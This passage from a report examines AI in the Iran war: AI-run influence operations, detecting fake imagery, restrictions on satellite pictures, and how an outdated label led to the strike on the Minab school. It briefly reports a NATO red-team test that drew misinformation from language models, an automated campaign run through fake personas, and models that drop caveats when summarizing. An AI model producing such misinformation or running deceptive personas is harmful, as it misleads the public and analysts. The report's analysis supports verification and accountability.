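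AI can do some of this work. In August 2026 Meta removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts belonging to an Iran-based operation that used AI to reach Americans, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Some of the accounts posed as ordinary Americans, and together they had thousands of followers.

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, tested eight language models with hostile prompts. The share of prompts that produced misinformation ranged from 5.75 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet to 80 percent for an open model whose safety training had been removed. An operator can choose which model to use, so the highest figure matters more here than the average.

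They also describe a seven-day campaign against a heart medicine, in which software ran five fake personas with very little human oversight. By their figures, it reached more than 85,000 users, and 347 real people began repeating its claims. They do not say how these figures were measured, or whether the campaign ran on live platforms or in a simulation. Without those details, the account is better evidence that the centre thinks such results are possible than that anyone has achieved them.

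One of the five characters was a sceptic whose doubts the others answered. Staging an argument this way undermines the test of whether sources could have disagreed, because readers see a disagreement being resolved. One operator wrote both sides, so the resolution is no stronger evidence than five identical posts.

The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 is a closer parallel to false reports about a building. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) investigated more than 50 fake X accounts that posed as Iranians and urged a revolt. On June 23, while Israeli aircraft were still bombing Evin Prison in Tehran, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of the strike. Within half an hour, two others posted that they had heard the explosions.

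Several international news outlets republished the video before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated. An analyst working that afternoon might have counted a video, two people who heard the blasts and several press reports as separate sources, though all of them led back to one operator. The network later put the same video in a fake BBC Persian bulletin, creating another false confirmation.

The prison really was bombed, so these posts did not mislead people about whether it had been hit. Fittarelli and colleagues think an Israeli agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network, but they could not prove it. They also found that few real users engaged with most of its posts. That is a serious weakness in propaganda, but it may matter much less when an analyst or an AI agent is searching for one building by name.

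### How researchers detect coordination

Linvill's team found the first 37 accounts in the Evin network by looking for behaviour that unconnected people would be unlikely to have in common. The accounts posted during the same hours, used identical strings of hashtags and had stolen or anonymous profile pictures. Fittarelli and colleagues then examined the wider network in more detail.

Timing was one of the clearest signs of coordination. Activity rose from about 9:30 a.m. Tehran time and began to fall after 6:30 p.m., a pattern much like an office workday. At least 75 percent of the posts came from X's website, although most people use the phone app.

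The accounts' histories also matched. The operators created all of them in 2023, but 99.5 percent of their posts came after January 2025. About half the accounts appeared to use the same uncommon email domain.

Shared content provided more evidence. Three accounts posted protest videos as if they had filmed them in their own neighbourhoods, but other users had published the same footage days earlier. Researchers can also collect the links that accounts post and map who reshares whom. Fittarelli and colleagues examined 83 accounts that had reshared a post by a related AI-generated "reporter". Seventy of them looked like paid promoters, and all 70 had also shared the network's posts.

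Each of these signs has an innocent explanation, so the case for coordination depends on their combination. Fittarelli and colleagues express "high confidence" that the network was coordinated and inauthentic, but give no error rate. Measuring an error rate would require a large set of accounts whose real owners are known. Platforms hold much of the data needed, and the researchers write that they could not confirm who ran the network because they lacked access to this data.

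Even a detector with a low error rate could flag more real people than fake accounts. Suppose 10,000 accounts post about a town under attack and 100 of them are fake. A detector that catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 2 percent of the real people would flag 95 fake accounts and 198 genuine ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to real people.

Witnesses in one town may be especially likely to trigger such a detector. They see the same explosion and post within minutes of each other. They share the same link to a casualty list, copy the same appeal for blood donors and use the same local hashtag. If the electricity comes on for two hours a day, they will all post then. Some will have opened accounts that week because the war reached them, and people who fear the authorities have good reason to hide their faces.

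Timing alone is weak evidence that accounts are coordinated. The first apparently genuine video of the damage at Evin that Fittarelli and colleagues found on X was posted one minute after the fake. A rule that grouped accounts by the minute they posted would have counted an apparent witness as part of the network.

Detection also takes time. Fittarelli and colleagues published their findings 113 days after the strike on Evin, quick enough to correct the historical record but far too slow to vet a target. An analyst with an hour can still compare hashtags and account ages, but will have much less evidence than the researchers did.

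Even a perfect detector of fake accounts would not show whether the real ones are independent of each other. Ten real people in a town may sincerely post that fighters have moved into the clinic because they all heard it from the same shopkeeper. Their accounts would pass every authenticity check, but the analyst would have only one source. To discover this, the analyst would have to ask how each person got the information.

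## Doctored, generated and miscaptioned images

A photograph can mislead, even though it seems more reliable than ten people repeating one shopkeeper's story because a camera had to be at the scene. The picture might show another town or another year, someone might have edited it, or an AI model might have generated all of it. Fabricated satellite pictures are hard to recognize because few people know what a real one should look like.

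Computer vision picks out objects in a picture, such as trucks and rifles. Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can also read signs, estimate the location from buildings and landscape, and guess the time of day from the light. If the picture comes with a caption, an upload date or coordinates from the phone, the model may use those too.

### False pictures from the 2026 war with Iran

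In the first days of the war, the commentator Maram Susli posted a video on X of a burning building and called it the CIA's headquarters in Dubai. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, traced it to a 2015 fire at a residential building in the neighbouring city of Sharjah. An AI system that labelled the video "building on fire" would have been right, because the only false details, the place and date, came from the caption.

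Software that looks for signs of tampering can't expose a false caption on a genuine picture. The usual check is a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies. One such search showed that a picture said to show Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire was an old photograph of the tower in fog. The method only works if there is an earlier copy to find, so it would miss a new photograph of soldiers outside one clinic captioned as showing another.

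Edited pictures can pass a location check because most of what they show is real. An X account posing as MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images, posted a picture of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery under plumes of smoke. The oil tanks matched those on Google Earth, but all the explosions were at nearly the same stage, according to DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026). A model could have identified the refinery correctly and then classified as real fires that no satellite had recorded. Comparing the picture with an original or searching it for repeated details can expose this kind of fake.

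Nothing the model extracts from a wholly generated picture is reliable, including street signs. ASL19's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* (2026) describes a fake video of Iranian missiles over an Israeli city that circulated on Telegram channels linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The same rooftop pattern repeated across the neighbourhood. Other fakes carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools put into the images they make. Summers found this watermark in a picture of Iran's supreme leader lying dead under rubble.

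A generated image can also illustrate a real event. PolitiFact reports that the Iranian embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated image of a child's bloody backpack and linked it to the Minab school strike. The strike did happen, so showing that the image was fake did not establish anything about the school.

Old fakes also recirculate as new footage. In September, a video of an American aircraft carrier on fire circulated as news, but it had been online since at least March, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026). In October, Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’ includes fake and old* (2026) examined a video that mixed fakes with genuine clips from Lebanon and Gaza.

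### Fake satellite pictures of US bases

The best-documented satellite fake came from the Tehran Times, a state-aligned English-language newspaper. It posted "before" and "after" pictures on X that supposedly showed the destruction of an American radar in Qatar. DW counted more than 950,000 views of that post. Agence France-Presse, in the Taipei Times (2026), reported millions of views in total as the picture spread in several languages.

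The site was really a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth image dated February 10, 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. A row of cars was still parked in the same places in the "after" picture, and buildings had changed shape or appeared where there had been none. Google's detection tool then found a SynthID watermark.

Iran had hit the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite pictures showed the damage. An analyst who used the fake to conclude that Iran had damaged the base would have been right by luck, but wrong about the details of what was destroyed. Two missiles had also struck Al Udeid, the base in Qatar. A rule that rejects pictures of implausible events would have been little help with this fake.

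A second fake supposedly showed the painted outline of an aircraft in Iran that US and Israeli jets had bombed. It carried gibberish coordinates and another SynthID watermark. *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026), by the satellite picture distributor Soar Atlas, recommends looking for a named provider and being wary of detail finer than commercial satellites can record. The first test is easy to fool. The false MizarVision account, for example, used the company's logo. Finding the picture on the provider's own channels is safer.

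The number of fakes is harder to establish. Brookings, a Washington think tank, counted more than 5,000 Community Notes, which users write to add context to other people's posts on X, that referred to AI-generated content after the war began. About 8 percent of recent notes mentioned AI, compared with 1.5 percent around the 2024 US election. Some of these notes may be wrong, since users can mistake a real picture for an AI-generated one.

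### Effects on military judgment

No published account shows that any of these pictures changed a military assessment. The closest evidence comes from a NATO exercise in late 2025, in which Reality Defender put deepfakes into realistic war scenarios. Experienced planners proved susceptible, according to GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*. Reality Defender sells protection against deepfakes, and the article gives no details of how many planners were fooled or what they decided.

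President Trump shared an AI-generated video in August that appeared to show US forces bombing Iran's Kharg Island. Walker (2026), in *Trump Shares AI Video, Appearing to Falsely Claim US Bombed Iran’s Kharg*, writes that it was not clear whether Trump thought the video was real. Either way, US commanders would know whether they had bombed the island.

The same is true of most of the war's famous fakes, because they showed American ships and bases. When posts claimed that Iran had hit the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, US Central Command could check with the crew. It has no such direct source for a clinic in enemy territory, so the fact that it wasn't fooled by images of a burning carrier is weak evidence of how it would treat a false picture of that clinic.

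### How well people and software recognise fakes

People are only slightly better than chance at spotting generated pictures. Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2025 that more than 12,500 players of an online quiz were right 62 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. They did better on portraits than on landscapes and city scenes, which are closer to what a targeting analyst examines. Satellite pictures may be even harder to judge. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that if someone changes a small detail in a satellite picture, "most likely nobody will notice."

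Software can do much better on photographs. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that a social platform ran on millions of posts a day. The detector reached 86 percent accuracy on a public set of highly realistic images and beat ten earlier methods by a wide margin.

Results for video are much worse. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested detectors on generated videos of crises, each matched with a real one. Its main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random real video; guessing would score 50 percent. Seven conventional detectors averaged 51.4 percent on the original files and 47.3 percent after simulated sharing on social media.

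The same experiment tested five vision-language models the researchers had trained further for the task. They caught 46 percent of the fakes in the original files but only 1.4 percent after the full simulation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on fake and real videos, fell from 59.5 to 47.1 percent.

Given these figures, the models must have accepted about 73 percent of the real videos at first and about 93 percent after sharing. By then they were calling nearly every video real, flagging about 7 percent of real videos and only 1.4 percent of fakes. In an even mix, a flagged video was therefore about five times as likely to be real as fake.

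Sharing an image online weakens detection because many detectors rely on faint statistical patterns in the pixels. Platforms shrink and compress uploaded images, which removes some of these patterns and adds others. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on text-heavy images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Moderate compression cut the best detector's catch rate from excellent to nearly zero in all six image categories.

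Compression can also affect a detector's scores for real and generated pictures differently. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026), saving real photographs in WebP, a common web format, shifted their scores by about one standard deviation, while the scores of generated pictures hardly moved. A correction based on real photographs removed most of that shift but moved the generated pictures' scores by nearly as much. A detector like this may partly measure how a file has been saved and shared.

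Laboratory scores on clean files are therefore a poor guide to war footage. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) addresses this problem by collecting images that are already circulating. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) describes a test set of 20,000 images that had been sent through eight platforms, two to six times each. The set also includes photographs of images on screens, which people often take.

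An analyst can improve the odds of a correct result by looking for the least degraded copy of a picture. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) points out that upload times can mislead, so this copy may be hard to identify. None of these tests measured performance on satellite pictures. DW did try a tool called ImageWhisperer on a supposed satellite view of burning Qatari oil fields, which had a visible Google Gemini watermark in the corner. The tool gave 73 percent confidence that AI had made the picture.

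Detection tools can also do harm by mistaking real images for fakes. Such a mistake could discredit a hospital's genuine video of an ordinary ward. Brookings notes that open-source investigators have used supposed detection tools to dismiss authentic images. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Mahsa Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot (2026) argue that generative AI gives every side a way to cast doubt on events that others have documented.

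A false caption may also mislead a vision-language model. Ailin Deng and colleagues reported in 2025 that ten such models tended to rely on text over pictures when the two conflicted, even on tasks that depended on the picture. A model might correctly identify armed men outside a building but take the building's name from an invented caption.

### Signed records of where a picture came from

Another approach is to record a picture's origin when someone takes it. The main standard is C2PA, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A compatible camera attaches a record of the device and, if the user allows it, the time and place. The record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the picture that changes if the picture does. The camera signs the record with a secret digital key.

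Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the picture without making a new record, the hash no longer matches the picture. Compatible editing programs add their changes to the record and sign it again, so a viewer can see that someone cropped the picture or added something to it.

A valid signature shows which key signed the file and that nobody has changed the file since. It does not show that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen. It also does not show that a caption added later is accurate.

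Most footage from a war zone has no signed record of its history. Many phones can't create one, and platforms and messaging apps often strip the data when they compress a file. A screenshot or a recording of a screen creates a new file without the original's history. People who film soldiers also have good reason to remove information that could identify the person filming. If analysts treated unsigned footage as suspect, they would reject footage from most real witnesses.

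X said it would suspend users from its revenue-sharing programme for posting undisclosed AI-generated war videos, but Brookings notes that this policy relies partly on metadata that people can remove. The SynthID watermark is embedded in the picture itself, so it can survive some copying, but it exposes only images from tools that use it. The investigators of the Tehran Times picture were lucky that it came from such a tool.

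### Working out where and when

When a file contains no reliable information about its origin, investigators can try to geolocate the picture, which means finding where it was taken. They list fixed features, such as a water tower, a bend in a road or the outline of a hill, and search maps and satellite pictures for a place where all of them fit together. One matching feature is weak evidence, since many towns have a similar mosque or school, but several at the right distances and angles are much stronger evidence.

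Language models can speed up this search. In 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its own travel photographs, and the best versions of ChatGPT outperformed Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. Newer models may well do better, but travel photographs are easier to place than images of a bombed street with little earlier imagery to match. A person still has to check that the features in the image match the suggested location.

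Shadows can test a claimed date or time. The height of the sun follows from a simple relation:

tan(sun's height in degrees) = object's height ÷ shadow's length

At Minab, the midday sun is about 55 degrees above the horizon on February 28, so a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of about 7 metres. In late June, the midday shadow is only about 0.6 metres. A picture that shows the long shadow can't be from midday in June, but it could be from mid-October, when the midday sun reaches the same height. Shadow length is therefore more useful for ruling out dates than for confirming one.

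An investigator can narrow the range further by comparing the cloud, rain and smoke direction in an image with satellite and weather records. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how Chris Osieck and colleagues investigated Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran. They modelled the smoke and wind using three sources of satellite data, then combined the results with social-media footage they had geolocated.

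The Washington Post's May 2026 check of Iranian satellite pictures shows how several of these methods work together. Iranian state-affiliated media had released the pictures, which showed damage at US bases. These outlets had an obvious motive to exaggerate, and the Tehran Times had already published a fake.

The reporters geolocated 128 of the pictures and laid them over the latest high-resolution images they could get from the American company Planet Labs, which showed how each site had looked before. They then looked for the same changes in newer but lower-resolution images from Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation programme. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, says they checked 109 of the 128 against images from Copernicus's Sentinel-2 satellites.

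Each Sentinel-2 pixel covers at least 10 metres of ground, so the images can show that a large building has burned but not whether a truck is parked beside it. That was enough detail for the comparisons, which suggested that the Iranian pictures were genuine. The Post counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 US sites. Its reporters found ten of the structures, which were missing from Iran's pictures, by searching Planet's older images.

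This method works well for checking damage, because a ruined roof will still be ruined when the next satellite passes. It would do little to test a claim that fighters had entered a clinic. Newer and sharper images would help if the claim involved vehicles, but they were hard to get during the war.

### Limits on commercial satellite pictures

Planet can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, and journalists had relied on it to investigate the Minab strike. On March 6 it began delaying new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. By March 10 the delay was two weeks (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). On April 4, at the US government's request, Planet began withholding pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*).

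Vantor, the other big American supplier, also restricted access but said it was following its own policies. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reports that Planet reopened its Middle East archive after nearly four months, but Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that Planet had only partly restored access by November. The limits had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon.

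On May 26, the US asked the EU to delay the release of satellite images, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). In a decision dated July 13, the Council of the EU (2026) ordered a 24-hour delay for data from Europe's Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites covering part of the Gulf of Oman.

The stated reason was to stop Iran from using the pictures to attack US and allied forces. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used any American supplier's images, and Iran had other sources. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem. He thought the indefinite limit probably had more to do with embarrassing discoveries, though he called this a guess.

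The harm to outside checking is clearer. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said the satellite imagery blackout removed independent verification in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people still dispute what happened. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that the limits also make it harder to tell what kind of building an attack destroyed. DW reports that fabricated pictures increasingly filled the gap.

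Some investigators bought satellite images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said competitors, including Chinese companies, quickly offered images of the places American firms had stopped showing. Armies can buy those images or use their own satellites, but a local reporter trying to show that no military vehicles were outside a clinic on a given day may be unable to do either.

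## How a false label survives review and becomes a strike

Even a careful report about a false post can lead to a false label. Suppose an AI agent writes, accurately, that one unverified post claims fighters have moved into a clinic. A staff officer condensing twenty reports into a page shortens this to "possible fighters at clinic". Whoever enters the site in a database may have to pick a category, and "possibly military" may not be one of the choices. A month later, another analyst finds the clinic listed as a military site and cites the database.

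Nobody in this hypothetical chain lied, and every step saved someone time. If each person who passes on the claim keeps the caveat 80 percent of the time, the caveat will survive five hand-offs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### How doubts get lost

The US Senate's intelligence committee found a real case of this in 2004, when it reviewed the prewar intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons. Analysts had based new judgments on older ones without carrying forward their uncertainty, a practice the committee called "layering".

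Language models may drop caveats more often than people do. In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee checked nearly 5,000 model-written summaries of scientific texts. Many turned a limited finding into a general one, and the odds of this were nearly five times as high as for summaries written by people. Asking the models to be accurate made them overgeneralize more. The study covered scientific texts rather than intelligence reports, but "according to one post" seems at least as easy to drop as "in a small trial".

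Databases also keep a claim in use after people have forgotten where it came from. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of potential targets. Each has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for updating its entry, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). If that agency falls behind, everyone who looks up the number gets the same outdated information.

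Checking one database against another may not catch a false label. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that none of the databases used to check the target had the embassy's correct location. One intelligence officer raised doubts by phone, but the strike went ahead.

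Legal review can miss this kind of error too. American doctrine separates target vetting, which checks the intelligence, from validation, which checks whether a strike would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. If a school has been mislabeled as a "naval facility", a lawyer may validate the strike after correctly reasoning that a naval facility is a lawful target.

### The school in Minab

The best-documented example of a wrong label is the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, which US missiles hit on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. The label came from outdated American records, and nothing suggests that anyone planted it. The case is therefore evidence of how a wrong label, planted or not, gets through review, but not of how often adversaries succeed in creating one.

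The building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Satellite pictures analysed by The Washington Post show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. Google Earth images show an outdoor play area as early as 2017.

There was also plenty of evidence online that the site was a school. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence* (2026) describes a school website with dozens of photographs of the children, and a local business listing with a picture of a sign marked "Girls School". Murals on the outer walls were visible in satellite images by 2018, and an image from December 2025 appeared to show people gathered in the schoolyard.

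The same public record also tied the school to the Guard. It was one of 59 schools in a Guard-affiliated network, and its website gave its address as "behind Asef Brigade", a missile unit. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers. None of this made the school a military objective, but a language model asked only whether the site had links to the Guard could truthfully have answered yes.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, says at least one American analyst recognized the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. A letter to the defense secretary from the Office of Senator Kaine says the school "continued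 to be revalidated" as a legitimate target.

The official database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

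Accounts differ on what the wrong label was. According to most, the records listed the site as an IRGC or naval facility, but one person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot target nearby and could not tell whether officials had confused the two. An Iranian news agency reported that the complex around the school included a furniture and appliance workshop, which might explain the factory label, though no investigator has publicly made that connection.

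### The reviews before the strike

Reviewers should have checked the school several more times before the war began. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers usually recheck the list of targets chosen in advance in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they notice something odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite pictures. A reviewer who saw only an old picture and an old label would have had little reason to ask for one.

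Formal target vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable for a commander. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used the formal vetting process. Three people who know the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation. Planners had also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack.

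Even a small error rate is dangerous when there are many targets. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by March 11. If reviewers had judged 99 percent of them correctly, 55 labels would still have been wrong.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut by 90 percent the civilian-harm teams that help commanders check that targets are really military and help compile no-strike lists. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own team went from ten people to one.

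The cuts also stopped one Pentagon office from updating the no-strike lists, which protect only the sites on them. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that colleagues already knew the list was out of date. The AP article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) also quotes an unnamed US official as saying that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

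### The dead

When news of the war reached Minab that morning, teachers began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school when the missiles hit, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. Several of the parents who had already arrived died with their children.

Iranian state media reported around 150 dead the next day and soon raised the toll to 168. The Iranian Red Crescent reported 175. In April the county prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a fetus.

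Airwars (2026), a London-based group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Its upper estimate is 168 deaths. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths and said there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The state of the bodies probably caused some of the confusion. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40 percent could not be identified at first.

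The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Military investigators had found by March that the United States was responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. Common Dreams also covered the plan in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

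### What part AI played

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people. In their account, the compound had probably been on a decades-old American target list, and AI mainly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had missed the changes in the satellite pictures, and had either missed or failed to record public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school.

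Bloomberg's later investigation, which cited people who took part in the Pentagon's internal review, attributed a larger role to the software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes their account that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility and that the Maven Smart System then included it in its recommended targets for the first day. According to these sources, some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They also said that work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts, and that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site.

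*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also draws on Bloomberg and lists heavy reliance on AI as one of several failures, along with the old intelligence and the compressed timetable. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

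These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People created the wrong label and failed to correct it, and software apparently passed it on with a recommendation attached. It is still disputed whether the recommendation made staff trust the label more. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on this because its sources had worked on the review, but they were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check what they said against the review's findings.

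If staff trusted the label more because Maven recommended the site, they counted the same evidence twice. A recommendation based on a database entry adds no evidence about the building beyond the entry itself. Maven would have made the same recommendation if the entry had come from a planted report.

### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Experiments suggest that this kind of trust is common. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, briefly showed people aerial pictures and asked them to identify enemies and civilians, then decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion before they made their final choice. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random.

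When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time, but after the advice they did little better than guessing. The pictures were designed to leave people unsure, which probably made them easier to sway. An analyst looking at a grainy image of a clinic may be just as unsure.

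Also in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more.

Professional training does not remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025 on a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half could consult ChatGPT answers with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half saw answers without those errors. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice. Diagnostic scores averaged 73 percent in the first group and 85 percent in the second.

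None of these participants worked in targeting. Military staff may be more sceptical than students, and they have colleagues and lawyers to consult. They also work under time pressure that no laboratory would impose, and if they wrongly decide not to strike, people on their own side can die. The experiments are good evidence that people defer to bad advice, but they can't be used to estimate how often staff in a command centre would do so.

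Deference to the software matters because the software has often been wrong. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may be much more accurate.

A badly calibrated confidence score can make a false label harder to catch. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force targeting program that was right about 25 percent of the time in unfamiliar conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. An officer who saw only the score would have had good reason to trust the program's output.

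### Vehicles and aid workers

Analysts have much less time to check a vehicle than a building, which they can in principle go back to. On August 29, 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota. Officials said the car had been full of explosives, but The New York Times found that the strike had killed ten members of one Afghan family.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. American forces had intelligence warning of an attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, and they watched his car for about eight hours. They saw men loading it with what were apparently water containers and mistook them for explosives. An Air Force review blamed breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

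Nobody had tampered with the video, but the operators expected a bomber, so ordinary errands looked suspicious to them. A planted report could create the same expectation. An outsider can hardly alter military drone footage, but someone who has been told that fighters use a clinic may draw the wrong conclusion from genuine footage of an ambulance crew carrying a long bag.

Something similar happened in Gaza on the night of April 1, 2024, when Israeli drones struck three cars belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen, one after another, and killed seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated the journey with the Israeli military. According to the military's inquiry, the operators believed they had seen a gunman on an aid truck earlier, and then mistook a worker's bag for a weapon.

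The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but it was not visible on the drone's camera in the dark. The people directing the strikes had not received details of the planned journey. As in Minab, someone in the military had the information that should have prevented the attack. The army dismissed two officers and said the strikes had broken its rules.

AI can contribute to this sort of mistake even when it detects something correctly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two farm workers died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. They had been on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm.

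There was a vehicle, so an object-detection test would have counted this as a success. Public posts are most likely to influence the separate judgment of whether the men inside were fighters.

### Did early Maven use increase civilian harm?

Airwars published Shabibi's study of early Maven use in Somalia on November 18, 2026. The military had brought Maven's models to Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after the United States began using AI in targeting, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it.

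The second finding is more secure. Supporters of military AI often argue that it will spare civilians by making strikes more precise, and a rise in harm challenges that argument. But Maven did not necessarily cause the rise. The military still keeps secret which strikes used the software, so outsiders can compare periods but not strikes with and without it.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the air campaign grew. More strikes under looser rules could have harmed more civilians even without AI. If the military released a list of the strikes that Maven supported, researchers could at least compare those strikes with others from the same months.

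The study is also a limited guide to poisoning because Maven did not yet have language models to summarize news or posts. Its errors would have come from what the cameras recorded and how people interpreted it.

### The changes after Minab

Maven now uses more public material. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report, says Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after Minab. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag anything odd or contradictory in it, and help analysts tell a civilian building from a military one.

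Strike planners now get more open-source intelligence about civilians near a target, and stricter rules require them to refresh planned targets before an attack. This is much clearer evidence that public material reaches targeting staff than anything in the Pentagon's older budget papers. The reports do not name the sources or explain what the software does when two sources disagree.

The changes make sense for a case like Minab. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag sites for a person to review. A system that compared the label "IRGC facility" with a school website, a business listing and a decade of satellite images should have found the conflict easily.

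A planted falsehood can produce the same kind of flag as a real database error. At Minab, the public record correctly contradicted the database, but a post claiming that fighters have taken over a clinic may itself be false. In both cases the software finds a disagreement between an old official entry and newer public material, and someone has to decide which to believe.

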